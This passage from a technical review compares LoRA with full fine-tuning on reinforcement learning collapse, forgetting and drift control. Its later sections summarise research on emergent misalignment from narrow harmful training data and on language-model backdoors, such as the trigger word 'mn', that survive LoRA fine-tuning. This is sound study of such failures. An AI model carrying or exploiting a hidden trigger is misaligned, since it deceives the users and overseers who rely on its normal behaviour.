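The learning rate is a more likely cause. Kazakov and Javat kept it at 0.00001 for every rank, with α at 32, and they acknowledge that tuning it separately for each rank could move the point of collapse. One rate may suit all ranks, since Thinking Machines Lab found that the best rate in supervised training changed less than twofold between ranks 4 and 512. But reinforcement learning may be less tolerant of error in the rate. It is therefore unclear from this sweep whether rank 128 fails in general or only at this setting.

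Thinking Machines Lab had found no such collapse at rank 128 with the same base model. Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to a combination of batch size, number of training steps, learning-rate schedule and other training details. The lab kept the learning rate constant during each run. When Kazakov and Javat tried a constant rate with a different kind of adapter, the reward peaked near step 200 and fell almost to zero by step 280, so they used a declining rate in all their main experiments.

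Larger batches, tested as a way to prevent the collapse, made it worse. At rank 64, accuracy fell from 73.1% with 64 answers per batch to 8.7% with 128 and 6.0% with 256. A second random seed gave almost the same results. Doubling the number of answers per problem to 16 did not help much, and accuracy at rank 256 was still only 6.6%.

The batch-size test also changed the number of training steps. Training still made only one pass through the data, so a batch four times as large meant 168 steps instead of 674. Even rank 8 reached only 20.3% with the largest batches, but its reward rose steadily and apparently needed more time. At rank 64 and above, the reward stayed close to its starting level for the whole run, and fewer steps alone don't explain that difference.

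This explanation is plausible, but it gives too little weight to the fact that Thinking Machines Lab chose the best learning rate for each rank. Repeating the runs at ranks 128 and 256 with several other learning rates would show how much of the collapse comes from the choice of rate. Until then, it is safer to assume that raising the rank can do harm in reinforcement learning, although it is mostly a harmless precaution in supervised training.

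Kazakov and Javat recommend DoRA and QuanTA, two adapters with more structured updates, as more stable than LoRA. QuanTA held up better than LoRA with large batches, scoring 65.8% with 256 answers per batch. The evidence for DoRA is weaker because they tested it only up to rank 64. At that rank and the standard batch size, LoRA had not collapsed either, and scored 73.1% to DoRA's 75.0%.

They also ran one comparison outside mathematics, on a collection of logic puzzles called Enigmata. LoRA at rank 8 solved 11.8% of the test puzzles and full fine-tuning solved 19.1%. They ran each method only once and didn't search over learning rates, so the result doesn't refute the claim that well-tuned LoRA matches full fine-tuning. However, the evidence for equal performance comes almost entirely from mathematics.

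### When every token receives feedback

The one-bit argument doesn't cover methods that give the model more detailed feedback. In one of these, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SRPO*, have a model review its own attempt at a problem and write short notes on what went wrong. The same model, with the notes added to its prompt, then scores every token of a new attempt that it wrote without them. Training makes the tokens that the better-informed copy prefers more probable. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on two models:

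| Model | Method | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Full fine-tuning | 73.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | LoRA, rank 128 | 71.7% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | LoRA, rank 64 | 70.0% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Full fine-tuning | 82.0% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | LoRA, rank 128 | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | LoRA, rank 64 | 78.3% | 85.1% |

On AIME 2024, LoRA at rank 128 reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's score on the smaller model. The test has only 30 problems, so the gap of 1.6 points is about half a problem. But full fine-tuning beat LoRA in all eight comparisons, and rank 128 always beat rank 64. These results fit the idea that richer feedback needs more capacity. Liu, Shi and colleagues suggest instead that detailed feedback suits low-rank updates, because the gap was smaller than one they cite from supervised training.

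Two details make either reading uncertain. The paper gives a single learning rate, 0.00001. If both methods used it, LoRA was probably training too slowly. The paper also says the rank-64 adapter on Qwen3-8B covered all the attention and MLP layers, but lists only 52 million trained parameters for it. Kazakov and Javat count 174 million at that rank on a model of the same size, so the adapter may have covered fewer matrices than described.

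In *Hybrid-LoRA*, Zhang, Zhu and Lee (2026) dispute the claim of equal performance, writing that LoRA and similar methods fall noticeably short of full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO, full fine-tuning scored 80.6% on MATH-500 and three competing methods scored 75.3 to 77.4%. However, none of the three is plain LoRA. Each fully trains about a tenth of the matrices, selected in a different way, and puts rank-16 adapters on the rest. The selection method proposed in the paper scored 80.2%.

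The main results include no model trained with LoRA alone, and all adapters used one fixed learning rate. The experiment may show that some matrices benefit more than others from full training, but it doesn't test whether well-tuned LoRA on all layers would have performed as well.

### How reinforcement learning uses an adapter's directions

If reinforcement learning changes the weights in only a few directions, limiting the rank of the update should barely reduce performance. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the singular values of LoRA updates during training. They trained eight Llama and Qwen models on GSM8K and MATH, all at rank 16, with four learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.005.

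They measured how widely each update spread its strength with

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the i-th singular value in the sum of the squared singular values. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2. Singular values of 3 and 1 give squared shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and an effective rank of about 1.4.

With GRPO, the effective rank fell during training at every learning rate, so the update became more concentrated in its strongest directions. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell at very low and very high rates, but at moderate rates it began to rise after about 25 steps. Supervised fine-tuning also worked best at these moderate rates, on the models that it improved at all. At low learning rates, GRPO also changed the update's directions much faster than supervised fine-tuning did.

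To find the cause, Liu, Wang and colleagues moved from supervised training to GRPO in steps:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on given solutions.
2. Training on the model's own correct answers, which it had written in advance.
3. The same, but with the group's mean reward subtracted, so that wrong answers count against the model.
4. GRPO, in which the model writes new answers as training proceeds.

The second setting behaved like the first, and the third like the fourth. The concentration therefore appeared when they subtracted the mean reward, and training on the model's own answers did not produce it by itself.

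Subtracting the mean reward removes what the gradients for different answers have in common. Answers to the same problem share much, so the gradient for answer i can be written as a shared part c plus an individual part dᵢ. If two of eight answers are correct, training on the correct ones alone gives a total of 2c + d₁ + d₂. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.25 gives each correct answer a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one a weight of −0.25. These weights add up to zero, so c cancels and only the differences between answers remain.

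Real gradients don't divide so neatly, and the researchers analyze a simplified model to explain why the subtraction concentrates the update. In this model, learning strengthens the few directions that respond most to the task, while random noise in the gradients spreads strength over many directions. Subtracting the mean weakens this spreading more than it weakens the learning. It also removes the shared part that kept successive updates pointing in similar directions, so the directions change faster. The analysis also implies that reinforcement learning should work best at low learning rates, as it does in practice. The analysis covers only plain gradient steps and groups of two examples, so the step-by-step experiment is stronger evidence.

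The concentration fits the success of low-rank adapters in reinforcement learning but can't fully explain it, because all the measurements come from inside a rank-16 adapter. They show how LoRA uses the directions it has, but not how many directions full fine-tuning would use to reach the same reward.

### Starting values that make training unstable

An adapter's starting values seem to matter more in reinforcement learning than in supervised training. PiSSA and MiLoRA, which were developed for supervised training, start the adapter from singular vectors of the pretrained weights. In *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models using each method with DAPO, a relative of GRPO, and the reward collapsed in both cases. Both methods produced larger gradients than ordinary LoRA and a larger KL divergence between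 the model's outputs before and after updates.

They blame the directions in which these adapters start and the singular values that scale them. The effect of the scaling is easiest to see with plain gradient steps and a multiplier of 1. Ordinary LoRA starts with B at zero, so the first step changes the product BA by −ηGAᵀA. If the rows of A are perpendicular and have length 1, this is the full fine-tuning step restricted to r input directions. PiSSA starts with both matrices nonzero, each scaled by the square roots of the singular values. To first order, the change is then −η(GAᵀA + BBᵀG), which multiplies the gradient along each starting direction by that direction's singular value, so for the same gradient, a direction with a singular value of 20 changes 20 times as fast as one with a singular value of 1.

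This account fits PiSSA better than MiLoRA, which starts from the smallest singular values. As a remedy, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues propose keeping B at zero and giving A perpendicular rows of length 1, taken from the singular vectors of the pretrained matrix. In their tests on mathematics, this was stable and outperformed ordinary LoRA. The stability probably comes mainly from the size of the starting values and the zero matrix B, because the random rows that LoRA normally uses are already nearly perpendicular when a matrix has thousands of columns.

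PiSSA also forgot much more than LoRA in the supervised comparison by Li, Lu and Liu. The claim that LoRA matches full fine-tuning is therefore about standard LoRA, and there is no reason to extend it to every low-rank method.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised training

Several groups have found that models forget less in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, varying the training settings, and compared how much each method forgot for a given amount of learning. As the model got better at the new task, its scores on six older benchmarks hardly changed with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most steeply when the new task was mathematics. A model that controls a robot arm showed the same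 pattern.

They then looked for a measure that predicted forgetting whichever method they used. KL(old, new), measured on prompts from the new task, worked better than the size of the weight change, the number of weights that changed or the rank of the gradients, none of which predicted forgetting consistently. A curve fitted to KL(old, new) accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small image classifier that they could study more closely.

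The classifier had to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and it could answer with any digit of the same parity. Forgetting meant getting worse at recognizing clothes, which it had also learned earlier. The task has many perfect solutions, some much further from the starting point than others.

Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the original model assigns a probability of 0.60 to 4, 0.19 to 8, 0.01 to 0, and 0.20 to the odd digits combined. One solution that earns the full reward removes the odd digits and scales up the rest in proportion, so KL(new, old) is ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats. Another always answers 0, which raises the KL to ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats.

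Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions closer to the original model, because it can only reinforce answers that the model already gives fairly regularly. Supervised training moves the model toward whatever labels it receives, even if they are "0" for every even digit. When Shenfeld and colleagues instead chose the labels that required the smallest KL divergence from the original model, the model forgot even less with supervised training than with reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from the solution it reaches, and supervised training can reach an equally good one with the right data.

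Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models of one to eight billion weights. They compared GRPO with supervised training on either a larger model's answers or correct answers that the model itself had written before training. Models trained with GRPO forgot less for a similar improvement on the new task. Removing GRPO's explicit penalty on KL divergence made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions.

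The reduction in forgetting came from on-policy data, meaning answers from the current version of the model. Answers the model wrote before training were not enough to prevent forgetting, but supervised training on fresh answers collected at the start of each pass reduced it substantially.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always forget less than supervised training, as a small simulation by Chen, Razin and colleagues shows. They represented old knowledge and the new task as two bell curves, and training had to cover the second without losing the first. When the model was a single bell curve, the objective that corresponds to reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than the supervised one (a loss of 0.70 against 0.64 in the overlap with the old curve). When the model had two curves, reinforcement learning moved one to the new task and left the other nearly intact, while supervised training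 lost 0.12 of the overlap. The researchers argue that real language models resemble the second case because they already behave in many different ways.

The learning rate could also be part of the explanation. When Chen, Razin and colleagues lowered the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning tenfold, the model forgot less, but it no longer reached the same score on the new task, even with more passes through the data. But they tried only two rates, and Joshi and colleagues found that, on two of three tasks, well-tuned ordinary fine-tuning could match a method that trains on the model's own answers.

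Reinforcement learning also doesn't always prevent forgetting. Liu, Shi and colleagues trained models on mathematics and then on coding. The AIME score fell from 68.0% to 59.3% with GRPO and from 60.0% to 48.2% with supervised training.

The concentration of LoRA updates in a few directions, which Liu, Wang and colleagues found when they subtracted the mean reward, probably doesn't explain better retention. Shenfeld and colleagues found that an on-policy method also stayed close to the original model even though it gave wrong answers no negative weight. Chen, Razin and colleagues likewise credit on-policy data rather than the way GRPO calculates advantages. An update can therefore use few directions without the model forgetting less, and a model may also forget less when its update isn't concentrated this way.

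### Equal reward does not establish equal drift

These studies of retention compare reinforcement learning with supervised training, not LoRA with full fine-tuning. The groups that did compare LoRA with full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, from Thinking Machines Lab to Kazakov and Javat, did not measure forgetting. The two methods earned equal rewards in those comparisons, but this doesn't establish that they forget equally, because models with the same reward can lie at very different distances from the original model, as in the even-digit example.

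There is some evidence that LoRA and full fine-tuning differ. *What Broke & Why* found that LoRA changed the weights much less than full fine-tuning did. That alone is little evidence about forgetting, because the size of the weight change did not reliably predict forgetting in experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues.

Kazakov and Javat found a more striking difference when they tested some of their DeepMath models on 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026. LoRA at rank 16 solved 9.95% on average over 32 attempts and full fine-tuning solved 1.35%, although the two had scored 76.2% and 77.3% on the DeepMath problems. Without the original model's AIME score, we can't tell whether full fine-tuning destroyed an ability or failed to add one.

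This result also conflicts with Thinking Machines Lab's finding that LoRA and full fine-tuning did about equally well on AIME after the same base model was trained on DeepMath. The learning rate is again a possible reason. Kazakov and Javat list only one rate for DeepMath, 0.00001. If they also used it for full fine-tuning, it was ten times the rate in Hugging Face's replication and may have damaged the model in ways that did not show up in its accuracy on DeepMath.

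However, in reinforcement learning both methods learn from the model's own answers, which should keep them fairly close to the original model. LoRA and full fine-tuning may therefore differ less in how much they forget than they do in supervised training on code. This is only a guess until someone takes models with equal reward, tuned as carefully as the lab's, and measures their KL divergence from the original and their scores on older tasks.

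## What follows for controlling drift

Someone who fine-tunes a model usually wants it to learn one thing and otherwise stay as it was. LoRA limits the rank of the update, which confines the change in each weight matrix to a few directions, but this alone does not ensure that the rest of the model's behavior stays the same. Rank is one of four things an engineer can limit. The others are the size of the update, the choice of directions, and the measured change in the model's behavior.

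### What a rank limit guarantees

Let u and v be vectors of length 1 and c a nonzero number, and consider the update

ΔW = c·uvᵀ.

The weight update cuvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors, has rank 1 for any nonzero c. Its Frobenius norm is |c|, so a rank-one update can exceed any limit on the distance from the pretrained weights. The layer's output on an input x changes by c(v·x)u, which is also proportional to c. LoRA puts no limit on c. In a rank-one adapter, c is α times the product of the lengths of B and A, so doubling both lengths makes c four times as large.

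A rank-16 adapter on a matrix with 4,096 inputs leaves at least 4,080 independent input directions unaffected, because BAx is zero whenever Ax is zero. But real inputs usually have a component along the other directions. Suppose every input to a layer is the sum of a part m that all prompts share and a part specific to the prompt. A rank-1 update that acts only along the direction of m adds nearly the same vector to the layer's output on every prompt, which is enough to change the model's behavior everywhere.

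In the opposite case, an update barely changes the model's outputs on old inputs. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) analyzes LoRA's forgetting in linear classifiers whose new training examples are nearly perpendicular to the old ones. A low rank isn't needed to limit forgetting in that setting, because full fine-tuning with plain gradient steps changes the matrix only along the inputs it trains on and so would hardly forget either.

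Rank does limit the size of an update if something else caps the update's singular values. With a cap of δ, the norm of a rank-r update is at most δ√r, so a cap of 0.5 at rank 16 keeps the norm to 2 or less. Ordinary LoRA has no such cap.

Lowering the rank can reduce forgetting, but often by reducing learning. Sawada and Goyal trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on a mixture of mathematics, Czech–English translation and instructions in Hausa. As they raised the rank from 4 to 512, the model learned more of the training mixture, with perplexity falling from 6.10 to 4.38, but it also forgot more, with perplexity on Wikipedia text rising from 13.62 to 15.53.

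### Broad misbehavior from one direction

The clearest examples of a low-rank update with wide effects come from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful data starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. Like Turner and colleagues in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Rao, Gong and colleagues used a single rank-one adapter in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice and set α to 256, which at rank 1 multiplies BA by 256. The share of misaligned answers to eight harmless questions rose sharply soon after training began.

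They also found that some results in this area depend on superficial features of the data. Retraining on good advice seemed to correct the model within 40 examples, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. The quick recovery largely disappeared once they made the lengths similar.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same data. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 answers to coding requests that contained unmentioned security flaws, then asked it eight questions that had nothing to do with code. A second model judged which answers were both coherent and misaligned:

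| Method | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% |

Misbehavior was most widespread under the tightest limit on the number of directions. Full fine-tuning moved the model's internal states about 1.75 times as far as rank-one LoRA did, so the distance moved did not predict misbehavior either. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn a separate solution to the task of writing insecure code, so training instead strengthens the model's existing direction for misaligned behavior in general, which partly solves the task. In their measurements, LoRA moved the internal states toward that direction and full fine-tuning moved them slightly away from it.

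The pattern is far from universal. In the 7- and 14-billion-weight versions of the model, the rate of misaligned answers stayed at or below about 2% at every LoRA rank. The training data also mattered a great deal, since the 32-billion-weight model gave misaligned answers 22% of the time after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice.

The LoRA runs may have differed in more than rank. Drake and Eberstadt used a variant that multiplies the LoRA update by α divided by the square root of the rank. If they kept α the same throughout, this multiplier was eight times as large at rank 1 as at rank 64. Their experiment is a good counterexample to the idea that low rank keeps changes narrow, but it doesn't establish that low rank makes them broad.

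### Limiting the size of the update

A lower learning rate or a smaller α usually produces a smaller update, and the frontier experiments of Liu and colleagues suggest that lowering the learning rate is often a better way to limit forgetting than lowering the rank. An engineer can also shrink an adapter after training by using

W = W₀ + s(α/r)BA

with s between 0 and 1. At s = 0 this is the original model, and at s = 1 it is the trained one. A single training run then gives a whole series of models to test. By the approximation of Liu and colleagues, forgetting should fall faster than learning as s shrinks.

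Real models may not follow the approximation closely, but the evidence on scaling down updates is encouraging. Halving a full fine-tuning update restored most of what CLIP had forgotten and kept most of the new accuracy. Xie and Alanwar found that scaling down the whole adapter evenly on Mistral worked about as well as setting a separate limit for each matrix. It is still unclear whether scaling down a strong adapter gives a better model than training a weaker one.

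Another option is to cap the strength of each direction during training. Sawada and Goyal tried norm-bounded LoRA, an existing method that builds the adapter so that no singular value of the update can exceed a chosen limit. On their mixture of tasks, at rank 896, it improved both retention and learning. Perplexity fell from 19.6 to 15.7 on Wikipedia text and from 4.77 to 4.40 on the training data. When they trained on Hausa alone, retention improved again, with perplexity falling from 21.1 to 20.1, but perplexity on the training data rose from 22.6 to 23.9.

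### Choosing which directions change

PiSSA starts an adapter from the strongest singular components of a weight matrix. MiLoRA starts from the weakest, on the theory that changing them should do little harm to the model's existing abilities. Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Least but not Last* by starting adapters at many points in between. They used a block of r consecutive components as each starting adapter and froze the rest of the matrix.

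They applied this to an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and trained it on 11 other image datasets. Averaged over the 11, the results at rank 32 were:

| Method | Accuracy on new task | Points lost on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89.23% | 7.05 |
| LoRA | 88.55% | 8.79 |
| PiSSA | 89.08% | 6.45 |
| Intermediate components | 89.21% | 2.57 |

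The intermediate adapter in the table starts a third of the way down the list of components. MiLoRA forgot less than PiSSA but more than the intermediate adapters. After training on photographs of textures, for example, MiLoRA lost 6.20 points on ImageNet, compared with 4.05 for the intermediate adapter and 11.03 for PiSSA. All three learned the new task about equally well.

An adapter can change components other than those it starts from, because training rotates its directions and they begin to overlap with frozen ones. This helps explain MiLoRA's poor showing. Quercia and colleagues found that adapters started from either the strongest or the weakest components disturbed the strongest pretrained component more than adapters started from intermediate components did. The starting point therefore still influences where an update ends up.

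The evidence on language models is less clear. Quercia and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on mathematics and measured forgetting as the cross-entropy between its predictions before and after training. This value is above zero even for an unchanged model. With intermediate components, the model scored 42.97% and had a forgetting value of 3.61. MiLoRA did worse on both, with 40.18% and 4.27. PiSSA scored only 39.46% but had a lower forgetting value, 3.26. The PiSSA and MiLoRA results came from each method's recommended settings, which used lower learning rates than the intermediate adapter. At the higher rate, some PiSSA and MiLoRA runs failed. The main advantage of intermediate components in this experiment may be that they tolerate high learning rates.

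The image results have a similar weakness, because every adapter used the same learning rate, 0.00002. *Learning Rate Matters* found that the best rate for PiSSA can be a tenth of the best rate for LoRA, so a comparison at a single rate can make one starting point look worse than it is.

Instead of choosing particular directions, Sawada and Goyal reward updates that spread their strength evenly. The reward grows with a measure of effective rank,

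(Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴,

where the σᵢ are the update's singular values. Multiplying every singular value by ten leaves the result unchanged, so the reward doesn't depend on the update's size.

With this reward, a rank-256 adapter reached a perplexity of 4.56 on the training mixture and 13.98 on Wikipedia text, compared with 4.61 and 14.20 for a rank-128 adapter without it. The adapter with more directions learned slightly better and forgot slightly less, the opposite of what the argument for low rank predicts. At rank 4 the reward gave no clear benefit, and at rank 1 it can't have any effect because its value is always 1.

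The reward can interfere with learning if it begins too early. In a 500-step run on Hausa, applying the reward from the first step lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 21.8 to 18.9 but raised perplexity on the training data from 22.6 to 24.7. When the reward started at step 400, Wikipedia perplexity fell only to 19.8, a smaller gain in retention, but training perplexity was 22.4, so learning did not suffer. Some of the benefit may come from limiting the update's size, since norm-bounded LoRA achieved much of the same improvement without the reward.

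A third approach protects individual adapter weights according to their importance for old abilities. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* uses the penalty

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²,

where θᵢ is an adapter weight, θᵢ⁰ is its starting value and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the average squared gradient for that weight on text like the pretraining data. Suppose two weights both move by 0.1, and Fᵢ is 50 for one and 0.5 for the other. The first adds 0.25λ to the loss and the second only 0.0025λ, so training favors changes to the second. In the simplest version, the whole penalty falls on B. The method computes Fᵢ before training, when B is zero and the gradient for A is therefore zero as well.

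All these methods depend on knowing which directions are safe to change, and a plausible guess can be wrong. Drake and Eberstadt tried to prevent misalignment by steering a model away from the misaligned direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The rate of misaligned answers instead rose from about 24% to about 50% over three repeated runs, while steering along random directions didn't raise it. But training perpendicular to the misaligned direction reduced the misbehavior when the training data was insecure code.

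### Penalizing changes in behavior

An engineer who cares about behavior can limit changes in behavior directly. Marek and colleagues train on the sum

loss on new data + λ·KL(old, new),

where they measure the KL divergence on replay data, meaning text like the model's pretraining data. The penalty places no restriction on the rank, size or direction of the update.

Few developers have access to their model's pretraining data. To generate a substitute, Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a document, and it wrote texts resembling research abstracts, essays on fairy tales and Python programs. In a small demonstration, they trained a model with two million weights on four tasks in turn, including addition and sorting digits. With ordinary training, the model lost the ability to do each earlier task, but it retained all of them when training also replayed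 examples it had generated itself.

The form of the penalty matters when the model didn't generate the replay text itself. One test on Llama replaced the self-generated text with pretraining data from another model, OLMo 3. The KL penalty still prevented nearly all the forgetting, but ordinary next-token training on the same text caused more forgetting than no replay at all. This is probably because next-token training changes the model's predictions to fit the unfamiliar text. The KL penalty only discourages the model from changing its predictions, so the text doesn't need to be as typical of the model's own training.

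The three benchmarks used to measure Llama's forgetting were all multiple-choice, so these results don't show whether the model could still write code or follow detailed instructions as well as before.

A KL penalty is also easy to combine with LoRA. The penalty compares the model's predictions during training with those of the original model. With full fine-tuning, this requires keeping a copy of the original model or storing its predictions in advance. With LoRA, temporarily switching off the adapter gives the original predictions.

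Replay can also help a model learn the new task, even though the model spends part of its training on old material, as Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*. They trained models with 150 million weights on general web text and then on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. Mixing web text into the second stage lowered the loss on the new material. Without replay, the model would have needed up to 1.87 times as much new data to reach the same loss. With Llama 3.1 8B, replay raised accuracy at navigating websites by up to 4.5% and at answering questions in Basque by 2%.

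The improvement was largest when the new material was rare in the first stage of training. However, replay requires more computation. If a fifth of the training steps use old material, covering the same amount of new material takes 1.25 times as many steps.

### Tuning for learning and retention together

Testing old abilities while choosing the training settings is simpler than adding a penalty. Joshi and colleagues worked out such a procedure for full fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size and tested each model on the new task and on nine categories of older abilities, including code, mathematics, instruction following and refusing harmful requests. They then chose the setting with the highest sum of

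gain on the new task + average change on the older ones.

Their Science task consists of multiple-choice chemistry questions, on which the original model scored 33.9%. The two ways of choosing gave these results, in percentage points:

| Choice based on | Science | Older abilities | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | +34.6 | −1.4 | 33.2 |
| Science score alone | +36.8 | −8.5 | 28.3 |

Choosing by the Science score alone gained 2.2 more points on chemistry but lost an average of 7.1 more points across the nine categories of older abilities, or about 64 points in total.

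The sum weights a point on the new task and a point on the average of all the others equally, which won't suit everyone. Joshi and colleagues therefore also use a forgetting budget, taking the largest gain among settings that lose no more than a fixed amount on average. With a budget of 2 points, the model gained 34.6 points on Science and 25.1 on tool use. With a budget of 3, it gained 35.6 and 28.5.

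A limit on the average loss can still allow a large loss in one category. The Science model that lost 1.4 points on average fell from 73.3% to 64.2% at following instructions, but a rise in coding from 60.1% to 65.9% partly offset this in the average. Someone who depends on a particular ability should set a separate limit for it.

Testing nine categories at 21 settings takes a lot of computation, and Joshi and colleagues found two ways to reduce it, the first of which is to test fewer categories. Of the 84 possible sets of three categories, 23 led to the same choices on Science as all nine did. They picked one of these sets: general knowledge (MMLU), competition mathematics (MATH) and the refusal of harmful requests (WildGuardTest). It also led to the same choices as all nine on tool use and bar-exam questions. The smaller set works because most abilities rose and fell together, but it could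 miss damage confined to an ability it doesn't test.

The second way is to try fewer settings:

1. Start with the smallest batch size and the middle of the seven learning rates.
2. If the model loses more than 2 points on the older abilities, move to lower rates, and otherwise to higher ones. Halve the remaining range each time until none is left.
3. Take the setting with the best sum so far and try it with the next larger batch size. Stop if that doesn't help.

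This procedure uses four training settings per task instead of 21. It would have found the best setting for Science and tool use, and one 2.7 points below the best for the bar exam. Joshi and colleagues calculated this afterward from existing runs on the same tasks that had suggested the procedure, so it may do less well on new tasks. They left low-rank training to future work, but the procedure should apply to LoRA with a higher range of learning rates.

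They had hoped to find a warning sign in the training run itself, so that they wouldn't need to test old abilities. They tracked the loss on the new task and how far the weights moved, using three norms and both absolute and relative distances. None of these measures differed noticeably between runs that forgot severely and runs that did not.

This can be consistent with the finding that lower learning rates reduce forgetting, because a lower rate need not mean a shorter total distance. In the first tool-use comparison, the mild setting used a fifth of the learning rate and a quarter of the batch size, so it took four times as many steps. If each step moves a weight by about the learning rate, a weight could travel at most four-fifths as far under the mild setting as under the harsher one. Yet the model still forgot far more in the harsher run. A limit on the norm can keep the weights from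 moving very far, but it can't replace tests of what the model can do.

### What removing an adapter restores

None of these controls guarantees that the original model can be recovered exactly, but LoRA does as long as nobody merges the adapter. Training never changes W₀, so switching off the adapter restores the original model, even if the adapter destroys every old ability while it is in use.

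An adapter can therefore be fully reversible and still cause severe forgetting. Suppose a company trains an adapter for customer support, and the adapted model becomes much worse at writing code. Requests that go to the original model are unaffected, but a customer who asks for code while the adapter is active gets a worse answer. Being able to remove the adapter helps only if the company can tell which requests need it.

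Full fine-tuning can also be reversed if someone has kept a copy of the original weights, though an adapter takes less storage. Once an adapter has been merged into the original weights, subtracting it can leave small rounding errors, because computers usually store weights with limited precision.

Methods that start from pretrained components need an extra step. *Learning Rate Matters* explains that PiSSA and similar methods freeze the residual matrix

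W₀ − B₀A₀,

where B₀A₀ is the starting adapter. Removing the trained adapter leaves this residual, which in PiSSA lacks the strongest components of the original matrix. To recover the original model, one has to add B₀A₀ back or reload W₀.

### When retention preserves unwanted behavior

A training method that preserves old abilities can also preserve old faults. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, studied backdoors, which are planted responses to a trigger known only to the attacker. They planted one in each of three language models, BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and a LLaMA model, so that a trigger in the text made the model choose the attacker's label more than 95% of the time. One trigger was the meaningless word "mn" and another was a short sentence about watching a film. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data and measured how often the trigger still worked. The table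 gives averages over the three models and two triggers:

| Clean training task | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 97.8% | 36.1% |
| Sentiment of product reviews | 95.9% | 54.5% |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical | 100.0% | 99.6% |

LoRA left nearly every backdoor intact, while full fine-tuning often weakened them. But full fine-tuning was unreliable even on sentiment, and the LLaMA model's triggers still worked at least 90% of the time on product reviews afterward. On grammar, full fine-tuning hardly helped.

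Clean data contains no triggers, so training on it does not directly penalize the planted response. The response fades only if the resulting weight changes happen to override it. Luong and Chen argue that LoRA's changes are usually too weak to do this and point in unhelpful directions. The models already did fairly well on most of the clean tasks, which left LoRA little to learn, and the largest singular value of its update stayed far below that of the pretrained matrix. The update also overlapped only weakly with the directions needed for the clean task, and it kept some overlap with pretrained directions that may respond to the trigger.

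For a simplified classifier with a single layer, they show that multiplying the update by s is sure to override the backdoor once

s > (b/a) × (σ_pre/σ_Δ).

Here b measures how strongly the trigger favors the attacker's label, and a measures how well the update supports the correct label even when the trigger is present. The last factor is the largest singular value of the pretrained matrix divided by that of the update. If a and b are equal and those singular values are 20 and 0.5, any multiplier above 40 is enough. If a is half as large, the threshold rises to 80. The rank doesn't appear in the condition.

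As this predicts, scaling up a trained adapter eventually disabled the backdoor. On film reviews, the trigger in the LLaMA model kept working at small and moderate multipliers but abruptly failed at larger ones, although the adapter's rank had not changed. A multiplier of 128 also made the model less accurate on clean text. So low rank was not what had protected the backdoor, at least in this case. The small size of the original update may partly reflect training settings such as the learning rate.

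Luong and Chen's remedy trains the adapter to avoid the main pretrained directions, then scales it until its largest singular value equals that of the pretrained matrix. On film reviews, this cut the word trigger's success rate in the LLaMA model from 100% to 2.3%, with 93.7% accuracy on clean text. But a strong new direction unlike the pretrained ones nearly fits the definition of an intruder dimension, and experiments that rescaled intruder dimensions suggest that they cause some forgetting. Luong and Chen measured accuracy only on the training task, so their results don't show whether the models lost other abilities.

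Tests of old abilities won't reveal a backdoor either, because a backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. If the model came from an untrusted source, a high retention score may mean that fine-tuning has preserved the backdoor too.
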